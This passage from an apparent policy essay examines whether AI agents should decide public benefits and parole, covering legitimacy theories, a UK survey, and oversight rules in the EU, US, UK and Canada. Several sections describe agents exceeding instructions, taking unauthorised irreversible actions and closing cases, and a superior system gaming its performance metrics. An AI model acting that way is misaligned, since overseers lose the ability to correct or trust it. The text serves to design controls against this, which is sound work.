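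Schmitz and Bryson would give AI no moral standing in the organisation. Their reason is that an official's fear of losing her post lasts, whereas an operator can remove an agent's trained response to penalties or erase its memory of them. This reason applies whether or not software could be conscious. Deleting a faulty agent may protect the public, but they compare calling this accountability to swatting a fly and claiming to have held it responsible. They prefer to think of AI as the organisation's muscles and ligaments, which make it more capable without choosing its direction.

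Their framework has three steps:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability to humans for every decision that AI affects. This covers suppliers and consultants, whose work must fall under someone answerable to the public.
2. Make sure that people can verify that the system works correctly in its setting.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy, meaning its faithful execution of the law, or its stewardship, meaning its ability to keep the state stable over the long term.

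The word "just" in the first step matters. Schmitz and Bryson say that the accountable person needs real discretion as well as something to lose. Someone with something to lose but no real discretion is a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system they could not control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The official who owns the agent in the tenant's case would be one if she took the blame for the missing note. But the framework does not explain how to divide responsibility among her, the department and the company, which is hard when each had some control.

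The second step is weaker than it looks. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a system's inputs and outputs without understanding its inner workings. For example, software marks the points on which two documents disagree, and a person reads both to see whether the software is right. They think such checks will remain possible as long as governments work from laws and produce results that people can read. But "£3,600" is readable, and an official would still have to go back to the payslip to see that it was misleading. For a hardship supplement, there may be no correct answer to check against.

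The third step is meant partly to preserve the protection of having many officials with different outlooks, some of whom will question a bad instruction. But its loss might become visible only in a crisis, after the officials had left. Schmitz and Bryson believe that most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other, but they do not test this on a real agency. They also admit that a government with bad intentions could use a transparent, well-ordered system to enforce conformity.

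Robodebt fits their main claim that people design accountability in or out. It also casts doubt on how much accountability a human at the end of each line of responsibility guarantees. The scheme had ministers, department heads and in-house lawyers, all with discretion and something to lose, and anyone who knew about the averaging could have checked it with a calculator. Investigators found two officials corrupt more than ten years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, and by then neither held a government job.

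## The argument that public acts need human officials

Suppose a government has learned from Robodebt. Its AI agent decides accurately and within the law, officials keep testing it, and someone with real power explains its decisions and corrects mistakes. Some philosophers would still object, because they think it matters who makes certain decisions.

The arguments for requiring human officials mostly come from a debate about private prisons. The objection that companies save money by hiring too few guards does not apply to a company that hires enough. Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, call objections of this kind instrumental. An intrinsic objection would apply even to the best private prison. If an intrinsic objection also applies to AI agents, improving them will not answer it.

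### Acting in the state's name

In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel distinguish executing the state's order from merely conforming to it. If a judge sentences a man to two years in prison, but a neighbour locks him in a cellar for two years instead, the man loses just as much freedom, but the state has not punished him. Dorfman and Harel think much the same is true of a company's guards, even guards who follow the judge's order exactly.

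What the guards lack, on this view, is a place in a shared practice. Public officials work out together, under the direction of elected politicians, what the public interest requires, and each defers to that judgement even if she would have preferred something else. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Some acts, such as punishment, achieve their purpose only if the state itself performs them.
2. The state performs an act only through someone who belongs to a practice of deferring to a shared public judgement.
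3. An AI agent cannot belong to such a practice.
4. So an AI agent cannot perform those acts for the state.

Deferring in this sense requires having a view of one's own and setting it aside for the public's sake. An agent that simply does as it is told only conforms, even if it follows instructions more faithfully than any official.

The best objection comes from Duus-Otterstrom and Andrei Poama, who argue that this reasoning counts against public prisons as much as private ones. A public guard may be bored and care nothing for the public interest. If his acts are still the state's because of his post and his orders, a legislature could perhaps extend the same status to a contractor or to software. If his acts are not the state's, states do much less than everyone thought. Dorfman and Harel could reply that the practice matters as a whole, and that a bad guard still belongs to it because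 his colleagues can criticise and correct him. That is a fair answer, but it is mainly an objection to AI agents that replace engaged officials, and it seems to leave room for an agent that works in a department full of them.

In *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel argue that public institutions act in citizens' name, so that citizens can be held responsible for what those institutions decide. They apply this theory to AI in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), arguing that a decision counts as the public's own only if it is transparent, open to challenge and open to public participation. They think AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that better engineering will not remove.

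Harel and Gadi Perl go further, arguing, in Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell's summary, that the algorithm rather than the public is responsible for its decisions, even when they are better than a judge's. This fits poorly with the ruling on the humanities grants, which treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. Harel and Perl could answer that a court can hold the government liable for a decision even if citizens do not share in it.

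The three conditions are more persuasive than the claim about responsibility, but they do not obviously require a human in every case. Citizens can debate a benefit formula, read it and appeal against its results, whether a person or a program applies it. They can do much less of this if an agent's criteria emerged from training without anyone choosing them. A human signature on the agent's decisions would not help much. In *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, Perl himself considers the usual reliance on human oversight inadequate.

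In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), Dorfman and Harel also argue that the cumulative effect of privatization is to cut the link between citizens and decisions, which erodes political engagement and the sense of shared responsibility. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) raises a similar concern about public administration, and predicts that it will remain even after engineers have solved the problems of bias and opacity. On this argument, replacing one caseworker would hardly matter, but replacing nearly all of them might, since few citizens would then know anyone who had ever made a public decision. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction about society.

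### Whether the state's own software is private

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Wrong of Privatization* (2021) that private actors lack the standing to make discretionary public decisions. Her argument comes from Kant. Kantians think that people cannot have liberty without a state. The legal scholar Volokh (2026) contrasts this tradition with Locke's, in which liberty exists independently of the state and the state is merely a means of securing it.

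Suppose two neighbours disagree in good faith about where one garden ends and the other begins. If one of them simply puts up a fence, she subjects the other to her will, even if she has put it in a fair place. Cordelli holds that rights become conclusive only under rules that express an "omnilateral" will, meaning one that is reciprocal, public and suitably representative. Her case against privatization can then be put like this:

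1. Nobody may settle other people's rights on her own private judgement, however good it is.
2. Officials may settle them only because they act for everyone, within a mandate and from a public point of view.
3. A private company that uses discretion acts on its own judgement, even if it has a government contract.
4. So the company's discretionary decisions lack authority.

The claim about companies does not apply to state-owned software, which has no shareholders and no private will. But Cordelli's theory also requires the decision to express a public will. If a supplier's training determines how the agent weighs debt against illness, the decision depends on a private judgement even though the state owns the software. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes privatization and automation as "intimately linked".

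A state could avoid this by training its own model. But if its officials never considered how the model should weigh debt against illness, the weighting would be nobody's judgement, and so not the public's. Cordelli's argument therefore seems to cover state-owned software that makes discretionary choices officials have not settled, but it does not cover a program that applies criteria officials chose.

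The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Debating privatization*, objects to what he calls "industrial strength" Kantian and egalitarian arguments. He thinks any reasonable person will find that some privatizations were good, some bad and many in between. Private garages in Britain, for example, decide whether cars are fit for the road, and few people think this wrongs the drivers. If Cordelli's argument implies that it does, that is a reason to doubt the argument. If the garages are an exception because their discretion is narrow and the state can correct them, the same exception could cover a narrow and well-supervised AI agent. And anyone who sides with Locke can reject the argument from the start, since on that view an instrument should be judged by how well it works.

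### Explaining power to the people under it

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern through algorithms owe an explanation to the people they govern. According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the explanation must be good enough for a reasonable person to work out whether the power over her is legitimate. The argument is that people are entitled to judge whether others hold power over them rightfully, and they cannot do this without knowing how and on what authority the power is used.

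This requires more than a reason for each result. A tenant who learns that she would have qualified on €120 less would also need to know who set the limit and whether the agent applies it to everyone. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both technical transparency and explanations like the tenant's can leave people dependent on experts and officials, and that explanations should help the public scrutinise power. Sarid and Ben-Zvi add in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents.

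One objection is that human officials are opaque too, and may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. A more serious objection to requiring a human official in every case is that Lazar's duty falls on those who govern, so a minister could meet it by explaining the agent's criteria and why she adopted them. The duty rules out an agent whose criteria nobody can state, but does not require a person to decide each claim.

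John Danaher, a legal philosopher, was more pessimistic in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), an article on rule by algorithm. He assumed that public procedures are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms may make both harder while improving the results, and the better results make them hard to refuse. Danaher considered resisting such systems and helping people keep up with them, but thought neither was likely to succeed without giving up other things people value.

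Danaher's argument is strongest where even experts cannot follow the decision. One objection to it is that most citizens have never understood how their government calculates taxes or sets interest rates. Some people do understand these decisions, though, and a determined citizen or journalist can find out how they are made.

### Being good at a decision and being entitled to make it

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that much writing about automated decisions confuses the question of who may hold power with the questions of how it should be used and for what ends, a distinction they take from Lazar. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern the use of power and don't explain why a particular person or company should have it.

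Their example is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You might manage her money much better than she does, but that does not entitle you to take it over. Similarly, an AI agent's good record would not by itself entitle anyone to govern through it.

The example works partly because the money belongs to the friend. A claimant has no right to award herself a hardship payment from public funds, so somebody else has to decide, and it seems natural to choose whoever decides best. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, treat power as legitimate roughly when it achieves the right ends better than the feasible alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that this does not answer the complaint that some citizens would still be ruling others who are their equals.

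Stone and Mittelstadt then consider three possible answers to this objection. Consent works badly because people often cannot go elsewhere. A defendant, for example, cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Reasons that every reasonable person must accept can settle questions about basic rights, but not how many harmless people a court should detain to stop one dangerous person. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which elected institutions decide who gets the power and set its limits, then leave technical matters to experts. Legislatures already do this with insurance, where they do not set individual premiums.

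Their paper therefore allows a larger role for AI agents than its title suggests. It implies that a government needs new authorisation when automation changes who holds power or what kind of power they hold, but a parliament could give that authorisation without requiring a human official for each decision.

### The case for letting the agent decide

Human decision-making also makes people wait, and a right to a human judge is of little use to someone whose case will never be heard. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, mentions court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

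Human officials are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in one US immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. A researcher interviewed in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?* suggests that AI could reduce corruption, since it has no friends to favour.

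Arbitrariness of this kind is especially awkward for Cordelli's view. If a refugee's fate depends on which judge she gets, private judgement is settling her rights. An agent that treated like cases alike might come closer to a will that represents everyone. A defender of human officials can answer that other judges, or a court of appeal, may notice when one judge is too harsh. An agent that was too harsh would be so in every case, with no colleague whose decisions could reveal the error.

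In *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, Jackson (2024) regards officials as trustees who use their own judgement on the public's behalf. She thinks the "transmission belt" picture, in which officials simply carry out the voters' will, is a fiction because hundreds of millions of people have no single will to transmit. Her view weakens the objection that an AI agent would interrupt a direct line from voters to decisions. But it does not clearly support giving authority to an agent, because a trustee has to take citizens' possible objections seriously, and a system that only predicts what officials used to decide would not do that.

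Defenders of delegating authority to AI agents can also point to independent central banks and courts. Few voters understand their work in detail, yet most accept that a central bank may raise their mortgage payments and that a constitutional court may strike down a law their representatives passed. If expertise and distance from politics justify giving these institutions authority, they might also justify giving it to an expert AI agent.

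### When the overseer understands much less

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this analogy fails once the agent understands far more than the people who oversee it. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians choose their successors. Each of these checks can make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, legislators can question the bank's leaders, and if the answers are poor, politicians can choose different leaders at the next appointment.

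The checks work because the overseers can judge the bank for themselves. Anyone can see that inflation is 6% when the target is 2%, and a committee can hire economists to assess the bank's explanations. Courts are similar. Rost notes that a 200-page judgment may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge think in broadly the same way.

Rost then imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, which at least tries to do its job. Its mandate is limited, humans can override it, and its authority lapses unless they periodically renew it. Even so, Rost argues, transparency, questioning and sanctions would all weaken together, because each requires overseers who can evaluate the system independently. The overseers could not follow its reasons or tell whether its answers were honest. The system might also understand the performance figures well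 enough to influence them, and be the only one able to tell whether they still measured anything worthwhile.

This also weakens the defence from results. Raz's theory lets people accept an authority whose reasoning they do not understand if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they need to be able to check its record. If only the agent can tell how well it is doing, its record cannot justify its power.

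Rost's conclusion concerns a hypothetical superintelligence and depends on how far the agent's abilities exceed those of its human overseers in the particular task. An official with a calculator can check a tax refund, however capable the agent that calculated it. Rost also assumes a single system and accepts that parts of the analysis might change if several systems checked one another. A legislature can switch off an agent without understanding it, just as it can replace a central banker without understanding monetary theory, but it would need to understand a good deal to know when to do so.

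### A tax refund, a prisoner and a better agent

Suppose a woman has overpaid her tax by £640 and an AI agent refunds it. The refund serves its purpose if she gets the right amount, whoever sends it. The law fixes the sum, so the agent has none of the discretion that concerns Cordelli, and the explanation Lazar would require is mostly arithmetic. None of these arguments gives much reason to involve an official. They give more reason if the agent withholds the refund because it suspects fraud, since it is then making a judgement about her.

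The arguments are much stronger when a prisoner who has served six years of a ten-year sentence asks for early release. An agent estimates that he has a 12% chance of committing another violent crime within two years. Even an excellent estimate does not determine whether 12% is too high. Parliament could set a limit of 10%, which would provide much of the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt want. Dorfman and Harel would still object, because refusing him release prolongs his punishment, and punishment expresses the community's condemnation, which a machine cannot do by comparing a number with a limit.

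Wisconsin's supreme court drew a similar line in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider the risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing, but required that they receive warnings about the program's limitations. Rost describes the result as allowing the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. COMPAS was a weak test of the principle, because later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers.

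Requiring human officials would harm some people if an agent made better decisions. Suppose an agent could release 50 more prisoners in every 1,000 than a parole board does, with no increase in violent crime. Keeping the decision with the board would then leave those 50 people in prison so that a human decides, and they might reasonably ask what they gain from it. Dorfman and Harel would have to answer that the whole community benefits, because it keeps responsibility for whom it punishes. That is a serious reason, but accepting it means a large sacrifice for those 50 people.

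The hardest case is an agent that decides better than any official. Suppose that for five years experienced officials compare its decisions on hardship payments with those of their best colleagues, without knowing which are which, and consistently prefer the agent's. Harel and Perl would still say that the agent's decisions are not public ones. But the officials' considered judgement supplied the standard, so the agent arguably expresses the shared public view better than a tired official does.

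Stone and Mittelstadt would add that an agent's better performance does not give its operators a right to decide. They also accept that a government can be justified in using power it has no right to hold, as apartheid South Africa was when it enforced its laws against murder. In a democracy the missing right is easier to supply, because parliament can authorise the agent by statute. Once it has done so, insisting on an official for every payment looks hard to defend if this leaves tenants worse off.

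However, the demonstration will not hold indefinitely, because it relied on officials who had decided thousands of hardship claims themselves. If the agent takes over all the claims, there may be nobody left in 15 years who can tell whether it is still better, and the department would be in the position Rost describes even without superintelligence. This is a stronger reason for people to keep making some decisions than the idea that every payment needs a human author. The older argument still has some force of its own for punishment, where part of the act's meaning is who does the condemning.

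### What the public thinks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in Britain react to AI in this kind of work. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. They registered their main predictions in advance.

Each participant read three short descriptions, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Some described human officials at work, and others described AI and its benefits. The rest described those benefits along with one of three drawbacks: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge it, or nobody knew how it reached its decisions.

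Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that control was slipping away, on scales from 1 to 7. Describing AI along with its benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation. It also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points from 4.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The results differed somewhat by policy area. Of the three areas, trust rose most for welfare, by 0.67 points, while the sense of lost control rose by only 0.23, which could be due to chance. For bail, trust rose by 0.38 and the sense of lost control by 0.43. This fits the idea that people mind automation more when someone's freedom is at stake, though the study was not designed to compare policy areas.

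The drawbacks had much larger effects. Each lowered trust to about half a point below its level for human officials and raised the sense of lost control to around 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI. Reading only about benefits raised trust in government but not support for further automation. Just 23% of that group wanted more AI, a smaller share than among those who read about human officials. Wuttke and colleagues think the system described had already met much of the demand.

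The results are harder to interpret because the descriptions presented the human officials as slow and error-prone and the AI as fast and consistent. The gain in trust may show only that people like quick refunds. The descriptions also presented the drawbacks vividly, and one text ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that real systems might provoke different reactions and that their participants were not a random sample.

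Abiri uses "legitimacy" as many sociologists do, to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. Surveys can measure that belief, but even a perfect survey could not establish whether an agent's power is in fact rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the belief can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron were respected until their misconduct came out. Mistaken beliefs about legitimacy may be especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day and algorithms look objective.

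The experiment shows how easily acceptance can change. Adding one paragraph about the state's dependence on AI lowered average trust from 3.71 to 2.70. If acceptance made power legitimate, a government could make its AI agents more legitimate by leaving that paragraph out.

People's sense that they have lost control is also an unreliable guide to whether they have. They might feel powerless before an agent that parliament directs closely, or comfortable with one that nobody directs. Their unease is still useful evidence, because people who distrust a system may stop cooperating with it, and some may have noticed a real loss of control that officials have missed.

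## Oversight that keeps authority with elected government

A parliamentary committee could check fairly directly whether an elected government still controls its AI agents, rather than rely on people's feelings, which are a poor guide. It could ask a department for the document that lets an agent refuse claims, a demonstration that someone can stop the agent, and the name of the official who has to explain its mistakes. If the department could not produce one of these, it would have failed the corresponding test.

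### Naming the decisions

Authorisation needs a statute, or an instrument published under one, that lists the decisions an agent may take. A clause that merely lets a department "use AI" would cover sorting the post and cancelling a tenancy alike. Even a deeming clause, which makes a computer's output the minister's decision, need not specify which decisions suit an agent. For the housing-benefit scheme, the instrument might provide that the agent:

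- may grant any claim that meets the income formula, up to £1,200 a month
- may refuse a claim only if two official records put the tenant's income above the limit and she has had 14 days to correct them
- may propose a repayment order, which takes effect only if an official issues it
- may grant the hardship supplement in the cases that published guidelines describe, and must pass every other request to an official

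An official would handle anything outside the agent's list of permitted actions. If the agent offered tenants a discount for settling their debts quickly, it would be acting without authority, even if the offers worked well. Members of parliament could read this list in two minutes, but not the agent's full instructions. The list could also expire after three years, so ministers would have to present evidence before parliament renewed it.

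A fixed list will sometimes be too narrow. When a new kind of tenancy appears, officials will have to decide claims involving it themselves until someone amends the instrument. This is inconvenient, but a human office also has to wait when it needs a new legal power.

### Permissions, money and the off switch

The Government of Canada's guidance on agents has the most practical advice about control, and is built on two principles, "bounded autonomy" and "recoverability". Bounded autonomy means an agent gets only the data, tools and powers its task needs. By default it can read and draft, and it gets the power to send, approve or spend only for the step that requires it. Recoverability means staff can pause the agent and quickly return everything to a safe state.

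A housing office could apply this in stages. For three months, the agent might only draft letters. If officials found few mistakes, it could then send grants, and later the simplest refusals. The office should also be able to reduce the agent's permissions. When the supplier replaces the model, the agent could go back to drafting until it passes the same tests.

Spending limits have to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent that may make hardship payments of up to £200 could still make 5,000 wrong ones overnight, at a cost of £1 million. A daily cap of £50,000 would stop it after 250 payments of £200.

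It is harder to guarantee that a department can halt its agent. Suppose the agent settles 6,000 claims each working day and the department switches it off for two weeks to investigate a fault. Unless something else can do the work, 60,000 claims will pile up, tenants will be left waiting for payment, and the minister will be under great pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. The department therefore needs a fallback, such as a conventional program to apply the formula and enough officials to handle urgent hardship cases, and it should rehearse using them.

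Likewise, a department can change supplier only if its own staff can write the agent's instructions and test its work. They might keep a set of 2,000 old claims on which experienced officials have agreed the right answers, run a rival's agent on them and see where the results differ. Otherwise the department has to rely on the supplier's own assessment of its product. The Canadian guidance also recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. This would help officials keep the experience they need to judge the agent.

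### When an agent works around a limit

Written limits alone are not enough. The Government of Canada warns that an agent may take shortcuts or pursue the wrong objective even when its prompt seems clear. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorised, irreversible actions. They argue that anyone who deploys an agent should now expect harm of this kind, even if its exact form is unpredictable.

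A housing office should therefore restrict what its agent can do, as well as what it is told to do. If the agent is not allowed to issue repayment orders, it should not have the login needed to issue them.

The Canadian guidance applies this to the agent that was supposed to draft replies but started triggering case closures. In the safer version, the software automatically pauses the agent and alerts staff when the agent tries to change a case's status. Staff can reopen the affected cases with a step they have tested in advance. The agent's actions go into a log that it cannot alter.

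### Records, reasons and appeals

An official who answers for an agent should be able to halt it without first asking a manager whose savings target depends on it. Under the Canadian guidance, her department should also pause, reassign or deactivate her agents when she leaves, unless someone else has explicitly taken them over. Otherwise, an agent could go on deciding claims for months after the only person accountable for it had moved to another ministry.

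An official who must explain an agent's decision later needs the instructions that applied that day, the version of the model, the records it consulted, each action it took and any human approval. American agencies have a good deal of freedom over what to keep. In new guidance, the National Archives outlines when they should preserve AI-related material but accepts that no single approach suits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). The retention rules do not cover AI that employees use for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That is reasonable when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but an agent's log may be the only evidence of why a tenant lost her benefit.

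The tenant also needs an appeal to a person who can replace the decision, not just ask the agent to try again. The human review proposed in the Hesse bill meets this standard, because the automated refusal ceases to apply as soon as the tenant requests a review. But Robodebt showed that an authority can lose appeal after appeal and keep using the same method. An official who overturns a refusal because the agent ignored a note about back pay should also be able to order a search for other claims with similar notes.

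### The rules now in force

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but most of them do not yet apply to benefit decisions. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance.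 The first of these standards came out only in October 2026.

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 will require a public authority that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority must also register its use of the system in an EU database, monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. Before first using the system, the authority must assess the risks to fundamental rights under Article 27, and set out how human oversight will work and what it will do if something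 goes wrong.

The 2026 changes also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This should matter less in a benefits office, because Article 26 separately requires trained overseers. Another change could help claimants by letting organisations that use AI process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to look for bias. The regulation's preamble mentions eligibility tools as an example. Without data on ethnicity, a housing office would struggle to discover that its agent refuses more people from one ethnic group.

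Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. People who think it requires too little have a different reason to dislike the delay, because authorities can use agents until December 2027 without meeting these duties. AI components of the EU's large border and justice databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

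The main American rules already apply. Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, issued them on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. The document concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices for such systems. Agencies must test the system before they deploy it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consult the people concerned. They had 365 days to document these practices, a deadline that passed in April 2026.

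An agency must stop or pause a high-impact system that does not comply with the required practices, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. But its chief AI officer can waive any of these practices if the agency publishes the waiver and a justification. Whether a system is high-impact also depends on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could similarly describe a benefits agent as helping the official who signs the decision.

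A future president could also replace M-25-21 without asking Congress, as quickly as it replaced the previous administration's 2024 memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and suppliers can find it hard to follow AI guidance on top of the ordinary procurement rules, especially in working out when to assess risks.

Britain used to prohibit significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed them if the authority tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Under data protection law, an agent may therefore refuse the tenant's claim under the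 income formula. But if it weighs her illness for the hardship supplement, the department needs either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that automated decisions can do serious harm without using protected data. In 2020, for instance, an algorithm marked down the exam results of disadvantaged pupils in England. The charity also worried that ministers could use regulations to define "meaningful human involvement". It wanted the Act itself to require a reviewer with the competence, training and authority to change the decision, and enough understanding of the data. That seems right, because an understaffed department has an interest in a loose definition, and the minister who writes it may run that department.

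Canada's rules are the most graduated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of a programme to publish an assessment of an automated system before using it. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. A department's top official must approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve those at the fourth. This comes closer than the other rules to making elected politicians authorise the riskiest systems themselves.

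The directive also requires the department to receive every released version of proprietary software that it uses, and the government keeps the right to test the software and have outsiders audit it. If last year's model refused a tenant, this access could let investigators examine that model instead of guessing at the reason. The requirement to receive every version would be hard to meet, though, for a language model that runs only on its developer's computers.

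### Rules written for predictions

Most of these rules assume that a system produces one answer, such as a risk score, and that somebody then acts on it. An agent may take 40 steps before it produces anything that looks like an answer. Suppose it writes to a tenant's old address asking for a payslip, and closes her claim when she doesn't reply within 14 days. She loses her benefit even though the agent never scored her or assessed her income.

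Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly and disregard it. This rule was written for systems whose output a person then acts on. When an agent closes a benefit claim itself, the overseer sees the decision too late to disregard it. The duties to let people stop the system and to keep logs fit agents better. The Act also classifies a system by the purpose its developer intended, which suits a program designed to score benefit claims. But an authority might buy a general office agent and later have it handle claims. Under Article 25, the authority can then legally become the system's provider and take on the developer's duties, which few housing offices could carry out.

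British law has a similar difficulty with sequences of steps, because its safeguards depend on identifying a "significant decision". Public Law Project gives the example of software that suspends someone's benefit while officials investigate a suspected fraud. Ministers could make regulations under which that intermediate step does not count as a significant decision. M-25-21 is better in one respect because it covers "actions" as well as decisions, but its coverage still depends on whether somebody relied on an output.

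The Canadian directive fits agents best. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that makes one decision in a series, or only summarises a file for the official who decides. An authority therefore cannot avoid the directive by having a human sign at the end. But the guide excludes straightforward legal criteria and calculations, so a claim that mixes a formula with discretion may be only partly covered. The directive also leaves out the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects most federal taxes. It requires a new assessment when a system's functions change significantly, but a small change to an agent's prompt can alter thousands of decisions without adding any function.

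### Proposals for agents

A proposal from November 2026 would build the legal limits into the software that connects agents to other systems. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to open a database, but Blycha and colleagues point out that these standards cannot establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. In their proposed "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", an independent registry links every agent to an identifiable legal person. Each agent also carries a machine-readable legal instrument, and software checks the agent's actions against that instrument and the law in force at the time.

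If the housing agent tried to send a repayment order for £2,000, the software would look up the agent and the department responsible for it, find that the agent may not issue such orders, and block the letter before it went out. Revoking the instrument would end the agent's authority everywhere at once, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

This would improve on a limit in a prompt because the check takes place outside the agent. It should work well for sums, deadlines and lists of permitted actions. For a clause such as "pay the supplement in cases of genuine hardship", the software would have to interpret the words, so the discretion would only move from one program to another. The registry also could not settle whether the department had the power to use an agent. If a court later held that it did not, every action the software had approved would still be ultra vires.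 Blycha and colleagues list agents outside the framework as one of its limits, and include practical testing and the registry's governance among the open questions.

The British government is preparing for agents that cause harm despite such precautions. The minister Narayan told parliament in October 2026 that the government had begun planning how to find out what went wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The work involves the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The government is also considering how organisations that run essential services could report near misses.

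The plan is at an early stage, and its focus on serious incidents may not suit benefit decisions. An agent that wrongly refuses 120 tenants a day doesn't crash anything or set off an alarm. The government could require departments to report any single fault that affects more than, say, 100 people, including faults they catch before the letters go out.

### Checking 150 decisions

Such faults are easy to miss one at a time, so authorities often check a random sample. If 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 150 contains no errors is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. The sample will therefore contain at least one error about 95% of the time.

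That only means the authority will probably learn that errors exist. If the agent decides 6,000 claims a day, 120 are wrong. The sample will contain about three of these, and the other 117 or so people will still get the wrong letter. The sample can also miss a rise in the error rate. If the rate doubled to 4%, a sample of 150 would still contain three errors or fewer about one time in seven.

The calculation assumes that the official who checks the files recognises every error in them. If she misses half, the chance that she finds at least one falls from 95% to about 78%. For hardship requests, two good officials may also disagree about whether there was an error.

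Errors that fall on a small group are even easier to overlook. If 60 of the 6,000 tenants have just received back pay and the agent gets half of their cases wrong, only 0.5% of all decisions are wrong, and a random sample of 150 would miss all 30 errors nearly half the time. Officials who suspected a problem with back pay could check just five files from that group and find an error about 97% of the time. So an authority should combine random checks, which can reveal problems nobody expected, with larger samples of unusual cases, refusals and cases where someone has complained.

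Checking a sample of decisions cannot show that an agent has the authority to make them. Every decision in a sample of 150 could be correct even if parliament never allowed software to decide.

### What oversight costs

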